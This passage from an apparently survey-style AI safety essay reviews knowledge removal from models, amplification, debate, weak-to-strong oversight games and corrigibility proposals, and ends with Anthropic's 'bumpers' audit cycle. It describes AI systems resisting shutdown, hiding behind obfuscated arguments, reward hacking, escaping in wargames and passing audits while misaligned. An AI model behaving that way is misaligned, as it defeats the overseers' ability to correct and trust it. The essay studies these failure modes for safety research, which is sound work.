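| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% |

For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning brought the score back almost exactly to its level before the clean-up. This suggests that the deletion had a lasting effect, while RMU mostly hid the remaining capability. The lasting effect is useful but modest. When Jin and colleagues used the same clean-up without deletion, the three models scored about 16 points higher after fine-tuning than they did with deletion.

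The paper emphasises a better result, in which Qwen3.5 ends at 42.8%. Here the developer fine-tunes the model with the new experts still attached, so that they absorb any dangerous knowledge that comes back, and then deletes them. This helps a company with its own training before release, but not once the weights are public, because anyone who fine-tunes the released model does so after the experts have been deleted, as in the table. An attacker would also use biology papers, which Jin and colleagues left out of their fine-tuning data.

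### Whether removal is futile

Siddiqui and colleagues discuss the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is so diffuse and interconnected that taking out a dangerous part would damage the model's general reasoning. The experiments support a narrower version of this objection, in which deletion damages knowledge close to the target but leaves general ability largely intact. After deletion and clean-up, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, compared with 85.8% after clean-up alone. On all the other subjects, the scores were 83.2% and 84.2%, respectively.

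RMU looks better on this comparison because it leaves neighbouring subjects unharmed, but that may mean the dangerous knowledge is still there too. A model that had really lost advanced virology would probably have lost some ordinary biology as well.

The damage to neighbouring subjects could be a serious drawback. Wikipedia's biology articles are fairly easy to tell from its history articles, and Spanish from English is easier still. But the same knowledge of a technique can serve both vaccines and weapons, and none of these experiments tried to remove one use while keeping the other. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate such uses cleanly.

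Siddiqui and colleagues reply that making a capability harder to recover is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone. Relearning biology took seven times as much training after selective gradient masking as after RMU. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, that relearning took about $3\times10^{17}$ operations, with half the fine-tuning text on other subjects. One modern AI chip can do that in less than an hour. If a model a thousand times larger needed the same amount of text, one chip would need hundreds of hours, which a small company could easily afford.

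Computing costs alone are therefore unlikely to stop anyone who has the weights and the right documents. Removal is more effective against people who lack one of these. Someone who can use a model only through a company's website can't fine-tune it freely, and an amateur with the weights may not know which papers to collect. Against these people, removing knowledge works much better than suppressing it, because suppressed knowledge can come back after a clever prompt or fine-tuning on unrelated text.

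The best evidence that knowledge can actually be removed from a model comes from small models. Shilov and colleagues' largest model had 254 million parameters, and distillation nearly matched data filtering only in models with about 100 million. GRAM's trend extends to 5 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues tried REX on much larger models, including one with 35 billion parameters, but deletion reduced the biology score's margin above chance by at most about a third.

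## How debate, amplification and corrigibility fare against the same tests

Removing knowledge from a model also makes it less useful. Amplification, debate and corrigibility are proposals for directing a system that keeps all its capabilities. Amplification and debate are training methods that help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown.

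### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method for training AI to do jobs such as designing a transit system, where no single person can show the AI what to do or tell whether it did well. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of a model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the person repeats the process with the improved model.

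At first X answers at random, so H can only answer simple questions, and X learns to copy those answers. With that help H can answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns too. If H always asks five helpers and X copies perfectly, the model does the work of six people after the second round, 31 after the third, and about 2.4 million after the tenth.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five small problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program in place of H. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. X needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a problem, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can break up interesting problems in the real world.

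Errors can grow from round to round. Suppose H makes a mistake 1% of the time, and a wrong answer from any of the five helpers spoils the result. A model trained on H's unaided answers is wrong 1% of the time, and over the next three rounds the error rate rises to 6%, 27% and 79%. H might prevent this by asking questions whose answers check one another. If two answers must be wrong to spoil the result, the error rate stays at about 1%.

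With the same checks, helpers that start out wrong 10% of the time would gradually improve, but those that start out wrong 20% of the time would get worse with every round. Amplification can therefore fail abruptly when the first helpers are too weak. The calculation also assumes that the helpers make independent errors, which is optimistic for copies of one model.

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano lists ways amplification might fail. It might magnify some kinds of error that are hard to control. He is counting on corrigible helpers to make the system robust to mistaken predictions, but accepts that corrigibility may be too hard to learn, or that amplification may not preserve it.

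*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version in which a human and several copies of the model inspect the model as it changes. The human gets more help as the model improves, but a deceptive model would be helping to inspect itself.

If amplification works, it meets Christiano's standard for scaling, because developers can repeat the same procedure with each better model. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, expresses the hope that the resulting AI would stay aligned and perform as well as any other. Achieving this depends on whether people can break the tasks that matter into smaller ones. Where they can't, a rival who trains directly on results will build the better system.

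### Debate

In debate, a second AI looks for mistakes in the first AI's work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. The second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, the second disputes one of the steps, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code, and the answer determines which AI gets the reward.

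Debate works only if the opponent can find the mistake. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one range does but can't tell which one to challenge. Arguments like this, called obfuscated arguments, have arisen in experiments without anyone planning them.

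The 2025 paper changes the opponent's job. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that part up in turn. A person judges the last part. The prover earns reward by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

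In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each range has a 10% chance of containing it. These estimates imply that the number isn't prime, even though each part of the prover's argument is probably true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can gain very little by disputing the estimates.

An honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one in which small errors about the parts have only a small effect on the whole. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. In a proof with 100 essential steps, one mistake invalidates the whole. The prover will lose with a correct but unstable argument because the estimator can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one, which makes debate less useful but not less safe.

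Let $\rho$ measure how much errors can grow at each level of the argument, and let $d$ be its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect to earn at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

A prover that is right a fraction $a$ of the time can expect at most

$$\frac{a}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. If $\rho$ is 2 and $d$ is 4, the honest prover expects at least 0.031, and one that is right 80% of the time expects at most 0.025 plus the margin. If $\rho$ is 4, these figures fall to 0.00098 and 0.00078, so training has to pick up a much smaller difference.

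The proof limits how much more computing power the estimator needs than the prover, but this limit grows more than eightfold with each extra part the prover splits a claim into. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires knowing the right answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong, and three of the authors later corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

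Even the corrected result shows only that the game rewards a prover for being right on average, not that the judge will reach the right verdict every time. That may be good enough for training a programming assistant, but not for approving plans if one wrong approval in a thousand could be catastrophic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also do not settle what happens when human judges make systematic mistakes, or when debaters hide information in the parts of an argument.

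### How often weaker overseers succeed

Debate and amplification both rely on weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems. Engels and colleagues estimated how often this works in four games between language models. They used the Elo scale from chess, on which an overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They also gave each model a separate rating for its play on each side of each game. The table gives their estimates for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below its opponent's.

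| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the killer hidden among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping, in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the judge contributes almost nothing at this gap.

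Engels and colleagues extrapolated these figures from the trends they found, because the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier, and those that played the opponent were only following instructions to deceive or escape.

The trends are more encouraging than the success rates. In debate, more capable models made better judges but hardly better debaters. In Mafia and Wargames, overseers also gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more, but only because stronger models produced working backdoors more often, and those backdoors were no harder to spot.

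Developers could also bridge a large gap in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only 66% of the time. That is still better than one large step with a 40% chance. But Engels and colleagues found that extra steps don't help if the opponent has the advantage when both sides are equally capable. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

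### Corrigibility

If oversight finds a fault, people still have to be able to correct it. Most goals give an agent a reason to prevent correction, because it can't achieve them once someone has switched it off or changed its goals.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues examined whether rewarding an agent for shutting down would make it corrigible. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps working and 0 if someone presses its shutdown button. It will try to stop people from pressing the button. If its designers raise the reward for shutdown to 20, it will try to get people to press it, perhaps by frightening them. If they set both utilities at 10, the agent has no preference between the two outcomes, so it has no reason to keep the button working.

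*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that the 2015 paper set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. One is that the agent should have no incentive to build other agents unless they also obey shutdown commands. The 2019 paper constructs agents that satisfy all five, but also gives a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than people would like. A proof that an agent meets a definition of corrigibility is therefore useful only to the extent that the definition captures what people want.

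According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a podcast with the researcher Max Harms, Harms thinks it is fragile to combine corrigibility with a goal such as curing cancer, because the goal keeps giving the agent reasons to resist correction. He proposes making corrigibility the only goal, though he calls even this "extremely dangerous".

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps the useful goal but puts it last. The agent has five objectives in strict order:

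1. defer to people
2. keep the off-switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid irreversible effects
5. do the task

Nayebi proves that if no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the off-switch, the agent's best policy is corrigible, even if the people in charge are irrational or know less than the agent does. The result extends to tasks with many steps and to errors in what the agent has learned, though the risk of failure grows in proportion to the errors. For example, if each step added a risk of one in 10,000, the total over 1,000 steps would be at most 10%.

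Strict ordering can paralyse an agent. An agent that can always make deference slightly more likely will never get to the task. Nayebi answers that the safety objectives are tests of a single step, which the agent can pass completely. For example, it can satisfy the first objective by waiting for approval.

The guarantee also assumes that developers can instill these objectives in the agent accurately enough to preserve their order. Suppose they give the off-switch objective ten times the weight of the task, and score both from 0 to 1. Disabling the switch should then lower the agent's total by 10 points, more than any task can add. But if the agent has learned to score a certain way of disabling it as a loss of only 0.05, the weighted penalty is half a point, and a task worth more than that will outweigh it. It isn't known how well the method would work in today's language models.

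*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes how an agent values its actions. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 100 if its goal stays the same and 20 if people change it. Normally it would gain 80 by preventing the change. Under this method, it can refuse any change without penalty, and it values each action by the reward it predicts it would get if it did refuse. That prediction is 100 whether or not it sabotages its developers, so it gains nothing by sabotaging them. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance. But as with MONA, the agent must optimise only for the present step.

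### Why safe motives are hard to test

A proof about an objective doesn't show that training has produced an agent with that objective. Carlsmith points out that developers can't check this directly without exposing people to real danger. If they rely on an AI's motives, they are giving it a chance to take control and trusting it to decline, and if it doesn't, they may not get to try again. To avoid that danger, they have to train and test the AI where it can't do serious harm and hope that its behaviour carries over to situations where it could, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

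He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. People are often confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even though the friend has never had a good opportunity. Developers can also test an AI in far more situations than anyone could test a person. But the AI may be behaving well only to gain their trust, and developers can't create some of the situations it will face, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer.

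Fewer tests are safe as AI becomes more capable. An AI good enough at persuasion might be dangerous to talk to at length, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computers. Carlsmith notes that limiting the AI's options can offset this. A strong enough box makes it safe to test whether a system will try to escape. But if the system can tell that escape is impossible, its good behaviour in the box is weak evidence about what it would do outside.

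### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, proposes that developers plan to catch and fix misalignment without waiting for a full understanding of it. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is a cycle:

1. Fine-tune a model to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. Audit it in many ways, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
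3. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the cause.
4. Rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change it and try again.
5. When the audits find nothing more, release the model gradually and keep monitoring it.

Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7, when it found reward hacking in partly trained versions and partly fixed it by changing the training. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 was similar, since OpenAI found the fault in tests before release. In the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source only after the damage was done.

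Anthropic expects the cycle to end after fairly few attempts, with a model that is very likely aligned. But repeated attempts can eventually produce a model that is merely good at passing the audits. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and 2% of misaligned ones. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, about 2% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, 66% of the models that pass are misaligned. In that case, it would take about 34 attempts on average for a model to pass, so a long run of failures is a reason to distrust the model that finally does.

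The plan isn't scalable in Christiano's sense. Anthropic designed it for early AGI at roughly the level of human experts, and expects its assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. Such systems might evade the audits in ways no human tester could have anticipated. Anthropic hopes that earlier, aligned systems will have advanced safety research by then, so the plan relies on insights that nobody has yet. Before AI reaches that level, the plan can fail gracefully, provided that misalignment shows up before it causes lasting harm and the audits don't all miss the same problems.

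### Which proposals need capability limits

The bumpers plan depends most on capability limits, because developers can rewind a model only while they control it. If the model has copied itself to someone else's server, retraining the original doesn't change the copy. Limiting what a model can reach gives audits time to find problems.

Amplification needs similar limits during training. Each round produces a helper more capable than any people have checked, so developers should keep it away from outside systems until they have inspected it.

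Debaters need fewer limits while they only produce text, but people will eventually run the winning code or carry out the winning plan. The guarantee for debate covers only average performance, so debaters also need limits wherever a single wrong verdict could be catastrophic.

An agent known for certain to be corrigible would need the fewest limits, since people could correct its mistakes as they noticed them. It would still need limits on actions that cause immediate and irreversible harm. As long as developers can't directly test whether an agent's motives are safe, they also need limits in case it is less corrigible than they think.

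All four proposals fit better with limits on what a system can reach than with limits on what it knows. An estimator that had never learned virology would be poor at judging which step of a virologist's plan was likely to be false. Developers may therefore have to leave dangerous knowledge in the systems that check others, but give the checking systems no means of acting on it.
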